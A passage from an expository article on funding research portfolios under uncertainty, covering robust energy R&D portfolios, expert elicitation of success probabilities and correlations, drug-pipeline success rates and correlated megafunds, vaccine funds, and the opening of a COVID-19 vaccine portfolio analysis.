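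The last portfolio costs more than the first under all three sets of forecasts, so by the paper's definition it should not be on the list. The published costs rule out two others in the same way. Removing these three portfolios does not change the main conclusions.

High funding for electricity from biomass is a robust choice because it appears in every undominated portfolio, and no undominated portfolio has low funding for nuclear power. A funder can therefore commit to high funding for biomass research and at least medium funding for nuclear research without deciding which experts to believe.

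This still leaves most of the budget undecided. High funding for biomass costs about a tenth as much as high funding for nuclear power, and less than even medium nuclear funding. The undominated portfolios cost between $47 million and $398 million a year, mainly because some include medium nuclear funding and others high. These amounts are themselves uncertain. Baker and colleagues label the high nuclear figure as $178 million a year for 20 years, a present value of about $2.7 billion at their 3% discount rate, but Díaz Anadón and colleagues list it as a present value of $178 billion.

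The largest disagreement concerns biofuels. With the Massachusetts forecasts, the three listed portfolios with low biofuel funding cost $19 trillion to $20 trillion, and the other ten cost $15 trillion to $16 trillion. Some of this gap may come from the calculation rather than the experts. The importance sampling may have been unreliable for the Massachusetts forecasts of biofuel efficiency. The Harvard forecasts also did not separate biofuels from biomass electricity, so the researchers split that funding evenly between the two.

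Robust choices stay robust if new evidence rules out some beliefs, but may stop being robust if beliefs are added. *Low carbon energy R&D portfolios that are robust when models and experts disagree* (Kanyako, Baker and Anthoff, 2022) combined the three sets of forecasts with three models of climate damage, making nine beliefs. It also replaced the 2°C target with a choice of carbon taxes. With a tax of $125 per tonne of carbon dioxide, sixteen portfolios were undominated. All had high funding for biomass electricity, as before, but four had low funding for nuclear power, so the earlier minimum for nuclear research no longer held.

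High solar funding, which had not been robust before, now appeared in all sixteen portfolios. Adding beliefs cannot create a robust choice, so this result must come from other changes to the model, such as the switch from a temperature target to a tax. There were 37 undominated portfolios with a $50 tax and 56 with no climate policy. A choice is therefore robust only to the beliefs that analysts include, and only for a particular goal and policy. The method will not reveal a mistake that all the experts share.

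### How much governments use these models

US law requires the Department of Energy to estimate the benefits of its research programmes each year. According to Chan and Díaz Anadón, the estimates do not have to include uncertainty or the effects of one technology on another. They often rely on anonymous experts who work in the offices that would receive the money and so have a reason to be optimistic.

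The department commissioned a model, the Stochastic Energy Deployment System, to deal with some of these problems. *Energy sector portfolio analysis with uncertainty* (Milford, Henrion and colleagues, 2021) describes how it works. The model draws technology costs at random from distributions that experts provided, then simulates how the energy sector and the wider economy would respond. After many draws, it gives the range of costs and benefits for a research portfolio and the probability of meeting a national technology goal. The model was meant to improve research decisions, but it is unclear whether it has changed any budget.

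Max Henrion and Samuel Baldwin, who worked on that paper, also contributed to *Informed investments in clean energy technologies* (Trancik, Baker and colleagues, 2025). It concludes that governments and companies sometimes use such research but could use it much more, and that many findings never reach decision-makers. Trancik and colleagues suggest that the models may be too expensive to run, inconvenient and opaque. They recommend simpler models that analysts can test by fitting them to older data and checking their forecasts against more recent years. They also want decision-makers to be able to change the assumptions and see the results.

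In the first comparisons with actual costs, models based on past data, such as learning curves, predicted better than expert elicitation. But such models are of little help for a technology with hardly any history.

Trancik and colleagues accept that analysts sometimes cannot produce a reliable quantitative forecast, even one with wide error margins. In such cases, they say, it is often appropriate to diversify fully across all energy technology options until better information arrives. This resembles the argument for holding stocks in equal weights.

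The advice does not settle how much each technology should get, because the shares depend on how the funder groups the technologies. Chan and Díaz Anadón sort their 25 technologies into six areas. An equal split by area gives nuclear power 17% of the money, while an equal split by technology gives its three reactor types 12% in total. Either share might be too small to pay for a demonstration reactor.

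## Asking experts for success probabilities and correlations

The forecasts behind these energy budgets came from expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probability judgments from specialists. Analysts also use it to assess vaccine candidates and make forecasts about AI. *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014) warns against using elicitation as a cheap substitute for research, and recommends it only when the best available evidence is insufficient for a timely decision.

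### Obtaining a probability

The analyst first defines success precisely enough that people who disagree about a project now will later agree on whether it succeeded. "Better batteries" is too vague, but "a battery costing under $60 per kilowatt-hour by 2035" is precise enough. The analyst also tells the experts which factors to leave out of their estimates. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* (Wiser, Rand and colleagues, 2021) asked specialists to forecast the cost of wind power but to ignore changes in interest rates and steel prices.

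Werner, Bedford and colleagues (2017) report in *Expert judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling* that the usual advice is to question five to ten experts. The choice of experts and setting affects the answers. Nemet, Anadon and Verdolini (2016) found that academics and US experts were less confident than others about energy technologies, and that in-person interviews produced more optimistic best cases.

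Each expert then gives a low, a middle and a high value. In the wind survey, the expert saw a 10% chance that the cost would fall below the low value, a 50% chance that it would fall below the middle one, and a 10% chance that it would exceed the high one. The analyst repeats the questions for each level of research funding. Suppose an expert's values for the battery are $55, $75 and $95 with the current budget, and $45, $65 and $90 with twice that budget. Drawing a straight line between the low and middle values gives a 20% chance of getting below $60 with the current budget and a 40% chance with the larger one. The funder needs both figures to see that the extra money raises the chance by 20 percentage points.

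For a return that can take many values, Werner and colleagues describe a shortcut that uses the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles:

expected return ≈ 0.63 × middle + 0.185 × (low + high).

If the three values are −20, 8 and 60, the expected return is about 12. An analyst who used the middle value, 8, as the expected return would miss much of the benefit of a rare large success. Dividing the distance from low to high by 3.3 gives a rough standard deviation, here 24.

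To check for overconfidence, the analyst also asks each expert questions from the same field to which the analyst knows the answers but the expert does not. About 80% of the true answers should fall between the expert's 10th and 90th percentiles. If only four out of ten do, the expert is probably overconfident, since a well-calibrated expert would do that badly less than 1% of the time.

### Equal weights or Cooke's method

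The simplest way to combine the answers is to average them. If three experts put a project's chance of success at 10%, 20% and 60%, the average is 30%. The experts could instead discuss the question until they agree, but then one forceful person may decide the result.

The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed a method that gives more weight to experts who do well on the questions with known answers. As Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, explain, it combines a score for calibration with a score for information, which rewards narrow ranges. Experts usually give 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, so the true answers should fall into the four resulting intervals 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. For N questions, the analyst calculates

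2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of answers that should fall in interval i and sᵢ is the share that did. The calibration score is the approximate probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a result at least this large by chance. The table gives two invented experts' results on 20 questions.

| Expert | Below low | Low to middle | Middle to high | Above high | Calibration score |
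|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 8 | 7 | 3 | 0.27 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.0001 |

An expert's weight is proportional to the product of their calibration and information scores. Even if B's information score is twice A's, A gets almost a thousand times B's weight. The analyst can also set a minimum calibration score and ignore everyone below it.

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) compared ways of combining many experts' judgments into a single prediction. Averaging the experts' probability distributions with equal weights and taking the median improved predictions by 29% over averaging their medians. Using Cooke's performance weights raised the improvement to 58%, so equal weights achieved half of the gain. Averaging whole distributions also preserves disagreement. If one expert's range is 10 to 20 and another's is 40 to 50, averaging the endpoints instead gives 25 to 35, which both experts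 consider unlikely.

A fair test of Cooke's weights needs questions that were not used to set them. In *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model*, Lin and Cheng (2009) therefore left out one question at a time, calculated the weights from the rest, and tested them on the omitted question. Both Cooke's method and equal weighting did significantly better than the best single expert.

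The method also needs suitable questions. An elicitation on foodborne illness at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used 14 questions, according to the magazine Resources, and at least one concerned a total for 2016. A research funder could ask about recently completed trials that the experts have not read about. But someone who estimates last year's figures well may be poor at predicting a breakthrough ten years away. When only a few questions are available, weighting the experts equally is probably safer, for much the same reason that equal-weight portfolios often beat optimized ones.

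### Three ways to ask about correlation

Correlations are harder to elicit than success probabilities, partly because there are so many of them. At two minutes each, the 190 pairs among twenty projects would take an expert more than six hours. A correlation is also harder to picture than a single project's success, because it describes a pattern over many outcomes and most research projects happen only once.

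The most direct approach is to ask experts for the correlation coefficient. Experts who dislike numbers can choose from a seven-point verbal scale that runs from a very strong negative relationship to a very strong positive one. The analyst subtracts 4 from the chosen point and divides by 3, so point 5 becomes a correlation of 0.33.

An analyst can also ask an expert for the chance that project B succeeds given that project A did. Suppose A has a 20% chance of success and B has 40%, but the expert would raise B's chance to 60% after hearing that A had worked. The chance that both succeed is then 12%, which gives a correlation of about 0.2. The same answer implies that B's success would raise A's chance to 30%, and that A's failure would lower B's chance to 35%. Checking these figures with the expert is useful because people often confuse the chance of B given A with the chance of A given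 B.

The analyst can also ask the expert what the projects have in common. For example, a theory of a disease might have a 50% chance of being right, and each of twenty projects might have a 40% chance of success if the theory is right and none if it is wrong. Each project then has a 20% chance of success overall, and any two have an 8% chance of both succeeding, so their correlation is 0.25. The expert has to estimate only 21 probabilities, one for the theory and one for each project. The weakness of this approach is that it treats projects as independent apart from the common factors somebody thought to name.

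Werner and colleagues describe a version of the common-factor question for project schedules. The analyst asks how much an expert could narrow the range of possible completion times after learning whether it had rained. If the range shrinks from ten days to five, the common factor, rain, accounts for 50% of the uncertainty.

### When the guesses cannot all be true

Correlations that look reasonable one at a time can be impossible together. Suppose three projects each have a 20% chance of success. A and B use the same laboratory method, so an expert guesses a correlation of 0.8. A and C rely on the same theory, so the expert guesses 0.8 again. B and C seem to have nothing in common, so the expert guesses zero, but these three correlations cannot all hold.

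If B and C each have a correlation of 0.8 with A, each succeeds in 84% of the cases in which A does, so both must succeed in at least 68% of those cases. Since A succeeds 20% of the time, B and C must succeed together at least 13.6% of the time. But a correlation of zero between B and C means that they succeed together only 4% of the time.

In general, a correlation matrix is possible only if no mix of the projects, including mixes with negative shares, has a negative variance. For three projects with correlations a, b and c, this requires

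1 + 2abc − a² − b² − c² ≥ 0.

The expert's guesses give −0.28. An analyst can repair the matrix by raising the zero or by shrinking the other correlations. But a repaired matrix that passes this general test may still be impossible for projects that either succeed or fail.

| Matrix | A and B | A and C | B and C | Passes the general test | Possible at 20% chances of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
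| Original guesses | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | No | No |
| Small increase for B and C | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.28 | Yes | No |
| All correlations cut by an eighth | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | Yes | No |
| Larger increase for B and C | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 | Yes | Yes |
| Larger cut for A's correlations | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | Yes | Yes |

Software often repairs the matrix automatically. A common method breaks it into uncorrelated mixes of projects, sets any negative variances to zero, and rescales the result. In this example, the method gives correlations of about 0.72, 0.72 and 0.03, a combination that is still impossible for these projects.

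The choice of repair also changes the apparent benefit of diversifying. If the projects have equal benefits, an equal split has 91% of a single project's standard deviation under the fourth matrix and 75% under the fifth. The expert should therefore choose between the two repairs. Werner and colleagues note that experts who disagree with an adjustment will have less confidence in the result. Correlations calculated from common factors do not need repair, because they all come from one consistent description of what could happen.

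### How well people judge dependence

The best-known experiments favor asking for a correlation coefficient over asking the conditional question, although the conditional question seems more natural. Clemen, Fischer and Winkler (2000), in *Assessing dependence*, compared six ways of asking in two studies. Asking directly for the correlation was the most accurate method, and participants found it less difficult than the others. The answers also varied less and were not prone to mathematical contradictions. According to Werner and colleagues, asking for conditional probabilities ranked fourth in accuracy, and asking for the chance of two things happening together ranked last.

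These results may not apply to research projects. The participants were business students with some statistical training, and they judged relationships such as those between height and weight or between stocks and market indexes. Nobody has seen as many fusion reactors succeed or fail as most people have seen tall and short people. Participants also had to estimate the chance that one quantity exceeds its median when another exceeds its own, which is harder than the conditional question a research funder would ask.

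Werner and colleagues also review experiments with less clear results. In one, 14 experts judged how sulphur dioxide emissions relate to fine particles in the air of Alabama. The three most accurate experts estimated correlations directly, but the conditional questions did better by another comparison. A different experiment supports asking about causes. Participants used a simulation to learn how three causes produced an invented effect, antigravity in an unknown rock. Their estimates were most accurate when the question concerned one cause at a time and allowed for unnamed causes. Direct questions about conditional probabilities gave the least accurate estimates.

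Winkler and Clemen (2004) found that combining answers from more experts or more methods can make correlation estimates more accurate, though each addition helps less than the one before. A funder could therefore ask each expert for both a correlation coefficient and a conditional probability, convert them to the same scale, and go back to the expert if they differ widely. Cooke's weights are harder to apply to correlations. In a study of rainfall, the experts who were best calibrated on single quantities were not the best at judging dependence, so an analyst who wants to weight correlation estimates needs separate test questions about correlations.

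### How past forecasts turned out

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, checked earlier forecasts against actual costs in 2019. The forecasts were made at most ten years earlier and covered nuclear power, solar panels, onshore wind, offshore wind and two kinds of electrolysis cell, which make hydrogen from water. The researchers compared expert elicitations with four statistical models that predicted costs from either cumulative production, as in Wright's law, or the passage of time.

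The models' ranges from the 5th to the 95th percentile contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. The models' middle forecasts were also closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies. But both approaches were too pessimistic, with middle forecasts above the actual cost for five of the six. Meng and colleagues suggest that widespread policies, along with social and market forces, changed the whole energy sector. If so, a common factor affected all six technologies, so they provide fewer than six independent tests. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* cautions that the result does not show that models are better in all or most cases.

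If experts are pessimistic and underestimate every project's expected return by the same amount, the best split of the budget stays the same, although the funder may set the total too low. Overconfidence does change the split, because it makes the experts' ranges too narrow. If the ranges are half as wide as they should be, the estimated variances and covariances are a quarter of their true size. In the two-programme example, a funder with λ = 0.02 would then put the whole budget in the riskier programme instead of 62%.

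Wind power provides a more detailed test. *Expert elicitation survey on future wind energy costs* collected forecasts from 163 specialists in 2015. Their middle forecasts were that costs would fall by 24% to 30% by 2030, depending on the type of wind power. They also gave low-cost forecasts, with only a 10% chance that costs would be lower still. Onshore costs actually fell by 28% to 36% between 2014 and 2019, and offshore costs by 28% to 49%. Wiser and colleagues report that these declines went well beyond even the low-cost forecasts.

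Cheaper borrowing and materials, which the survey had told the experts to ignore, explain only a small part of the error for onshore wind. Wiser and colleagues suggest that the experts also underestimated how quickly turbines would grow and how much competitive auctions would lower prices. The more accurate experts had predicted lower costs and given wider ranges. Experts with broad knowledge of the industry did better on onshore wind than specialists in components, while the type of organization they worked for made no difference.

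A statistical model would not have helped in this case. Onshore wind costs had historically fallen by 10% to 20% with each doubling of capacity, but from 2014 to 2019 they fell by 35% to 46% per doubling. Offshore costs had been rising before 2014, so a model that extended the trend would probably have predicted further increases, while the experts at least correctly predicted a decline.

In 2020, Wiser and colleagues surveyed 140 experts, who expected costs to fall by 37% to 49% by 2050. The percentages were similar to those from 2015, but the starting costs were much lower, so the predicted costs for 2050 were about half the earlier ones. The experts' onshore forecasts implied a fall of about 13% per doubling, close to the long-run average and far below the recent rate.

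One proposed remedy for narrow ranges is to have technical experts and specialists in policy and technology adoption revise forecasts together over several rounds. In a pilot study, forecasters who received briefings on political, economic and social influences gave wider ranges than those who did not. Wider ranges would have helped with wind power, but the pilot did not show that the forecasts were more accurate.

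Sievert and colleagues (2024) used a newer method in *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*. They had experts rate how complex a technology's components are and how much each installation needs customizing, rather than estimate costs. They then used past data on similar technologies to turn the ratings into rates of cost decline. For onshore wind, solar panels and concentrated solar power, the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%. The researchers made this comparison after the costs were known, so it is a weaker test than a real forecast.

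All of these tests concern the costs of technologies that companies could already build. A forecast that a research project will succeed is harder to check. Suppose experts give 50 independent projects a 20% chance each. If they are right, 5 to 15 successes would be unsurprising. If each pair of projects has a correlation of just 0.1, the plausible range widens to 0 to about 24. A funder could then complete all 50 projects and still not know whether the experts' probabilities were accurate.

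## Drug pipelines and funds that pool many compounds

Drug companies can replace some of this expert judgment with past success rates, because almost every new drug goes through the same stages. After laboratory and animal tests, a phase 1 trial checks safety in perhaps 10 to 50 people. Phase 2 looks for a benefit in 50 to 500 patients, and phase 3 tests for that benefit in thousands more. The company then applies for approval. At each stage a compound either moves on or stops, so an analyst can count how often drugs of a given kind have succeeded. The data company Citeline (2026) listed 22,940 drugs in active development at the start of 2026.

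### Success rates

Chancellor (2024), in *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*, analysed 10,954 development programmes from 2014 to 2023, each covering one drug for one disease. Of the drugs that entered phase 1, 47.3% moved on to phase 2. The success rate was 28.0% for phase 2, 55.0% for phase 3 and 91.8% for the approval stage. Multiplying the four rates gives a drug entering phase 1 a 6.7% chance of reaching the market. Earlier versions of the analysis put that chance at 10.4% in 2014, then 9.6%, then 7.9%.

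The rates differ widely by disease area, and estimates of them also vary widely. The table compares Chancellor's figures with those in *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US*, which cover an earlier period and use slightly different drug categories.

| Disease area | Chancellor | *Costs of Drug Development* (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Blood | 19.1% | 17.8% |
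| Skin | 17.0% | 8.5% |
| Eyes | 11.2% | 13.9% (11.6–16.2) |
| Infections | 8.4% | 15.5% (10.9–21.7) |
| Heart and circulation | 6.0% | 7.1% (3.6–15.3) |
| Brain and nerves | 5.3% | 6.7% (4.0–12.9) |
| Cancer | 4.7% | 4.1% (2.2–8.6) |
| Lungs | 4.5% | 8.6% (5.3–11.7) |
| All | 6.7% | 8.5% (3.9–16.1) |

Both sources rank blood disease drugs highest by success rate and cancer drugs near the bottom. But Chancellor gives skin drugs twice the success rate of infection drugs, while the other source gives infection drugs almost twice the rate of skin drugs. A funder who entered these rates into an optimizer would shift money toward skin drugs using Chancellor's rates and toward infection drugs using the other source's.

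Drug success rates depend on company decisions as well as biology. Phase 1 success fell from over 75% in 2006–2008 to below 40% in the latest three-year window. Chancellor attributes the fall to companies now looking for signs of benefit in phase 1 and dropping weak drugs sooner. Companies also abandon drugs that work but would sell poorly.

The decline may have stopped. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that industry-wide success rates in 2025 were the same as the year before. AI-assisted drugs at small companies had a phase 1 success rate of 75%, well above that of comparable drugs, but their phase 2 rate was ordinary. If their later stages matched Chancellor's averages, about 10.6% would reach the market. Roland cautions that the group is small, and too few of these drugs have finished phase 3 to analyze.

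### One compound or 150

In 2012, Jose-Maria Fernandez, Roger Stein and Andrew Lo, who also worked on the NIH frontier, proposed a "megafund" that would buy the rights to many drug compounds, pay for their trials, and raise part of its money by selling bonds. Bond investors have far more money than the venture capitalists who usually finance early drug development, but they will not lend against a single compound that will probably fail.

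Fernandez and colleagues give a simplified example of a compound that costs $200 million to develop over ten years and has a 5% chance of success. A successful drug earns $2 billion a year for ten years, which is worth $12.3 billion at the time of approval. The expected payoff is therefore about $615 million, or a return of 11.9% a year. But an investor in one compound loses everything 95% of the time and earns 51% a year otherwise. They give the standard deviation of the annual return as 423%.

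A dollar invested in one compound pays about $61 after ten years with a probability of 5% and nothing otherwise, so the standard deviation of the ten-year payoff is 1,339%. Dividing by √10 gives an annual figure of 423%, which is easy to misread. This conversion suits stocks, whose returns build up year by year, but a compound in this example pays nothing until the end. Its annualized return is either −100% or 51%, with a standard deviation of only 33%. The 423% figure is still useful for comparing one compound with many, because pooling reduces it in the same proportion as the ten-year figure.

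Suppose a fund splits its money equally among N compounds, each with a standard deviation of σ, and every pair has a correlation of ρ. Each share is 1/N, so the portfolio's variance has N terms of σ²/N² and N(N − 1) covariance terms of ρσ²/N². Adding them and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of

σ√(1/N + ρ(N − 1)/N).

As the fund grows, the first term under the root shrinks toward zero and the second approaches ρ, so the standard deviation never falls below σ√ρ when ρ is positive. The table applies the formula to the 423% compound.

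| Correlation | Standard deviation with 150 compounds | Limit with any number | Independent compounds that would diversify equally well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 0% | 150 |
| 0.1 | 138% | 134% | 9.4 |
| 0.2 | 192% | 189% | 4.9 |
| 0.5 | 300% | 299% | 2.0 |

If the correlation between compounds is 0.1, a $30 billion fund with 150 compounds is no better diversified than a $2 billion fund with ten independent ones. Buying more compounds would barely improve diversification, so the larger fund's managers would do better to look for compounds that fail for different reasons.

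Correlation matters even more to the bondholders. Fernandez and colleagues let the 150-compound fund issue bonds that promise $24.6 billion after ten years, an amount that two successes would cover. If the compounds are independent, the chance of fewer than two successes is 0.4%, low enough for a top credit rating. The fund could then borrow $16.8 billion at 3.85% a year and raise the other $13.2 billion from shareholders. The published expected return for shareholders is 21.5% a year, but this appears to leave out repaying the bonds. Subtracting the repayment lowers the return to about 18%.

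If a common factor gives each pair of compounds a correlation of 0.1, the fund still averages 7.5 successes, but very low and very high counts become much more likely. The chance of fewer than two successes rises to roughly one in three, which is too high for the bonds to get a top rating.

### The simulated cancer fund

Fernandez and colleagues also used the histories of 733 cancer compounds that entered trials between 1990 and 2011 to estimate how often a compound advances or fails in a six-month period. A phase 2 compound had an 84.5% chance of still being in phase 2 six months later, a 6.7% chance of having reached phase 3 and an 8.5% chance of having failed. They then simulated two funds with 7.5-year bonds, 500,000 times each. One fund bought early compounds and sold them when they reached phase 2. The other bought phase 2 compounds and held them until approval where possible.

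| | Early-stage fund | Late-stage fund |
|---|---|---|
| Compounds | 100 preclinical, 100 in phase 1 | 100 in phase 2 |
| Capital | $5 billion | $15 billion |
| Senior bonds (paid first): interest, chance of default | 5%, 0.01% | 5%, 0.06% |
| Junior bonds: interest, chance of default | 8%, 0.87% | 8%, 0.60% |
| Shareholders' average annual return | 8.9% | 11.4% |
| The same without bonds | 7.2% | 7.2% |
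| Shareholders' chance of a loss, with and without bonds | 20%, 17% | 10%, 17% |

Borrowing made a loss less likely in the late-stage fund, though it normally makes shares riskier, because it let the fund invest in 100 compounds instead of 40. Returns like these would not attract venture capitalists, but Fernandez and colleagues thought they might suit pension funds, which were aiming for about 8% a year.

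The simulation assumed that each compound would succeed or fail independently of the others. This assumption is too favorable for 100 cancer drugs, some of which act on the same biochemical pathways. The simulation did include a correlation of 0.2, but only between the prices at which the fund could sell its compounds.

### Correlated successes

In *Financing Correlated Drug Development Projects*, Lo and Siah drop the assumption that compounds succeed or fail independently. Their model gives each compound a score that combines a random number shared by all the compounds with one specific to that compound, and the compound advances if its score clears a threshold. The threshold sets the compound's success rate, and the weight on the shared number sets the correlation between compounds. The fund in their model raises $575 million, a little over half of it from bonds, and buys 23 preclinical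 compounds for rare diseases. It sells them once they have completed phase 2, or earlier if it needs cash.

| Correlation between successes | Shareholders' annual return | Chance of a loss | Chance of default on junior bonds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.9% | 10.9% | 0.20% |
| 0.1 | 11.4% | 15.9% | 0.36% |
| 0.2 | 11.0% | 19.3% | 0.54% |
| 0.3 | 10.6% | 22.2% | 0.75% |
| 0.4 | 10.3% | 24.4% | 0.87% |

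The senior bonds almost never defaulted in any of these cases. This fund withstands correlation much better than the 150-compound example, largely because its compounds have a 29% chance of passing phase 2, whereas those in the example have a 5% chance of paying anything. The fund can also sell half-finished compounds to pay its debts. A public research funder usually has no buyer for a half-finished project, and even a drug fund might struggle to find one in a bad year.

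Errors in the success rates affected the expected return more than errors in the correlation did. Lowering the success rate at every stage by a tenth cut the return from 11.0% to 6.7%, while raising it by a tenth lifted the return to 15.0%. Raising the correlation from 0 to 0.4 changed the return by only 1.6 percentage points, although it more than doubled the chance of a loss.

An error of a tenth is small compared with the differences between databases. Lo and Siah took their success rates, 75.9% for phase 1 and 48.8% for phase 2, from *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* (Wong, Siah and Lo, 2018), which used 406,038 trial records from 2000 to 2015. Chancellor's rates for all drugs are 47.3% and 28.0%, which would make a compound only about a third as likely to get through both phases. Drugs for rare diseases tend to succeed more often, which may explain part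 of the gap.

The correlation between drug projects is much less certain than their success rates. Lo and Siah searched for historical estimates of it and found none, so they assumed 0.2. They considered this conservative because many rare diseases come from a single faulty gene, and the genes are mostly unrelated. The value has since become something of a convention. *Financing repurposed drugs for rare diseases*, a study of a portfolio of eight drugs, also uses 0.2 for the correlation between successes.

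### A vaccine fund with a poor expected return

Barberio, Becraft and colleagues (2022), in *Accelerating vaccine innovation for emerging infectious diseases via parallel discovery*, derived most of their correlations from biology. They scored the difference between each pair of pathogens from 0 to 1, using family relationships, general features, genome size and protein sequences. They used one minus this score as the correlation between vaccines against the two pathogens. The highest correlation between vaccines against different pathogens was 0.64, so they assumed 0.8 for two vaccines against the same pathogen.

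This is a reasonable way to rank pairs by correlation, but it is weaker evidence for the size of the correlations, because a difference score of 0.36 may not correspond to a correlation of 0.64. Checking the scale would require a record of which vaccines had failed together.

The simulated fund had 120 mRNA vaccine candidates against ten known diseases, such as Zika and Lassa fever, and a hypothetical "disease X" that causes a pandemic. At the researchers' baseline rates, a candidate has about a 27% chance of getting from the laboratory to emergency authorization, so the vaccines are more likely to succeed scientifically than most drugs. The fund still lost an average of 6.0% a year over twenty years. It spent $17.7 billion and took in $7.5 billion, and its net present value was −$9.5 billion. It made money in just under 10% of the simulations.

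A calculation using the researchers' round numbers shows why pooling did not help. Suppose a candidate costs $200 million and has a 25% chance of success. Each year has a 10% chance of a local outbreak, in which a successful vaccine would sell 10 million doses at $20 each. Over twenty years, one candidate has expected sales of $100 million, half its cost. Ten independent candidates cost $2 billion and have a 94% chance of producing at least one vaccine, but expected sales rise only to $378 million, because a second vaccine against the same disease mostly takes customers from the first.

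Pooling projects with separate markets doesn't change the expected return per dollar. Here the candidates share a market, so pooling lowers the return because each additional success is worth less. The most profitable choice is to fund no candidates.

If a pandemic has a 1% chance of happening each year and a vaccine for it would sell a billion doses, a single candidate has expected sales of $1 billion. Barberio and colleagues describe this as a loss, but the candidate costs $200 million, so its expected profit is $800 million. Six candidates would raise the expected profit to about $2.1 billion, but ten would raise it to only about $1.8 billion, because each candidate after the sixth adds less in expected sales than it costs.

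The full simulation shows the same pattern. Increasing the number of candidates by half raised spending by almost half but revenue by only about 5%. A higher correlation made returns more volatile and also lowered the expected return, because all the vaccines against a disease were more likely to fail together. The fund needed a price of $69 a dose to break even on its average annual return.

The same vaccines would be worth a great deal to the public. On average they prevented or contained 31 of the 45 outbreaks in the simulation, and they had a 66% chance of stopping a pandemic of disease X. A government that counted lives saved as the return could therefore fund a portfolio that no private investor would accept, as many governments did with COVID-19 vaccines.

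### Choosing which compounds to develop

These fund simulations take the list of compounds as given. The vaccine fund holds 23 candidates against West Nile virus, which averages 500 infections per outbreak, but only seven against Lassa fever, which averages 300,000. Barberio and colleagues deliberately left out optimization, though they suggest one improvement. If three candidates for the same disease pass phase 2, the fund could test two in phase 3 and the third only if both fail. This resembles Scherer's option of building prototypes in sequence and would also cause delay.

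Gary Blau and colleagues published a model in 2004 that chooses which drugs a company should develop, and in what order, when it has too few staff and laboratories to develop all its candidates at once. Companies usually make such choices in review meetings. The model simulates the whole pipeline many times for a given order, including links between drugs, such as two products that would compete for the same patients. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the better solutions, then searches for an order with a high expected profit and an acceptable risk.

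Blau and colleagues used the probability of losing money, rather than variance, as their measure of risk. In the 150-compound example, the fund spends $30 billion and needs three successes to recover it, so it has a 1.8% chance of a loss if the compounds are independent. If each successful drug were worth $20 billion instead of $12.3 billion, two successes would be enough and the chance of a loss would fall to 0.4%. The standard deviation would rise by 63%, so a manager who penalized variance would count the larger payoff as extra risk.

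The probability of a loss suits drug development better for this reason, but it ignores how large the loss is. A 1% chance of losing a dollar counts the same as a 1% chance of losing everything. This measure is also at least as sensitive to correlation as variance is, so planners still have to guess how the drugs are linked.

### Companies and funds that tried pooling

Nobody has yet launched a pure megafund, according to *The Health of Nations Fund*, a paper on financing global drug development. It suggests that investors may have lacked accepted ways to measure the risk of a drug portfolio, including the chance that bonds backed by drug projects would default. Royalty Pharma, which comes closest on the financing side, had over $8 billion in assets and about $4 billion in bonds by 2012. But it bought shares of the income from drugs already on the market or in late trials, so it avoided most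 of the scientific risk that a megafund is meant to spread.

Other companies have pooled drug programmes without issuing such bonds. One is BridgeBio Pharma, which develops treatments mainly for rare genetic diseases. In *Applications of Portfolio Theory to Accelerating Biomedical Innovation*, Kumar, Lo and colleagues (2024) present it as portfolio theory in practice and say that low correlations between its programmes made early-stage development cheaper to finance. Neil Kumar is BridgeBio's chief executive and Lo co-founded it, so this is an insiders' account. *The Health of Nations Fund* also counts Roivant Sciences, which licensed drugs that larger companies had dropped, as a successful example.

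Centessa Pharmaceuticals followed the theory more closely. The investment firm Medicxi founded it in late 2020 by combining ten single-drug companies working in fields from haemophilia and cancer to narcolepsy. It went public in May 2021. The biotechnology newsletter Owl Posting considers it a truer example of Lo's idea than BridgeBio or Roivant, and concludes that the model did not work. But ten compounds that each had Chancellor's average chance of approval would have produced no approved drug half the time, even if their outcomes were fully independent. Centessa is therefore weak evidence against a fund of 150 compounds, though it shows that spreading money across unrelated diseases is not enough when there are few compounds.

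Finding unrelated compounds may also be getting harder. Conter and Ion (2025), in *Financing Innovation with Correlated Projects*, found that drug programmes increasingly cluster on the same biological targets, which makes their approvals more correlated. They also found that more companies now cite lack of money as the reason for stopping a project, most often when raising money from shareholders is expensive. A shortage of money is a common factor that comparing genes or diseases would not reveal. If it affected a pooled fund, the companies that might buy the fund's compounds would be short of money too.

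## COVID-19 vaccine candidates across platforms

In 2020, governments had to decide which COVID-19 vaccines to pay for before trials showed which ones worked. Factories take months to prepare, so waiting for the results would delay doses, but paying for factories during the trials meant losing the money if a vaccine failed.

Ahuja, Athey and colleagues (2021), in *Preparing for a Pandemic*, calculated how many candidates each country should back and how much factory capacity it should buy for each. They revised their inputs throughout 2020, and their published results use the August figures.

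### Four levels of failure

Vaccine developers use a few basic technologies, called platforms. An inactivated vaccine contains killed virus. An RNA vaccine carries genetic instructions that cells use to make a piece of the virus, and a viral-vector vaccine delivers similar instructions inside a harmless virus. Platforms have subcategories, such as adenovirus and measles vectors.

In the model, a candidate succeeds only if nothing blocks all COVID-19 vaccines, its platform, its subcategory or the candidate itself. Its chance of success is therefore

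q(overall) × q(platform) × q(subcategory) × q(candidate),

where each q is the chance that no problem arises at that level. Success includes large-scale production soon after approval as well as good trial results.

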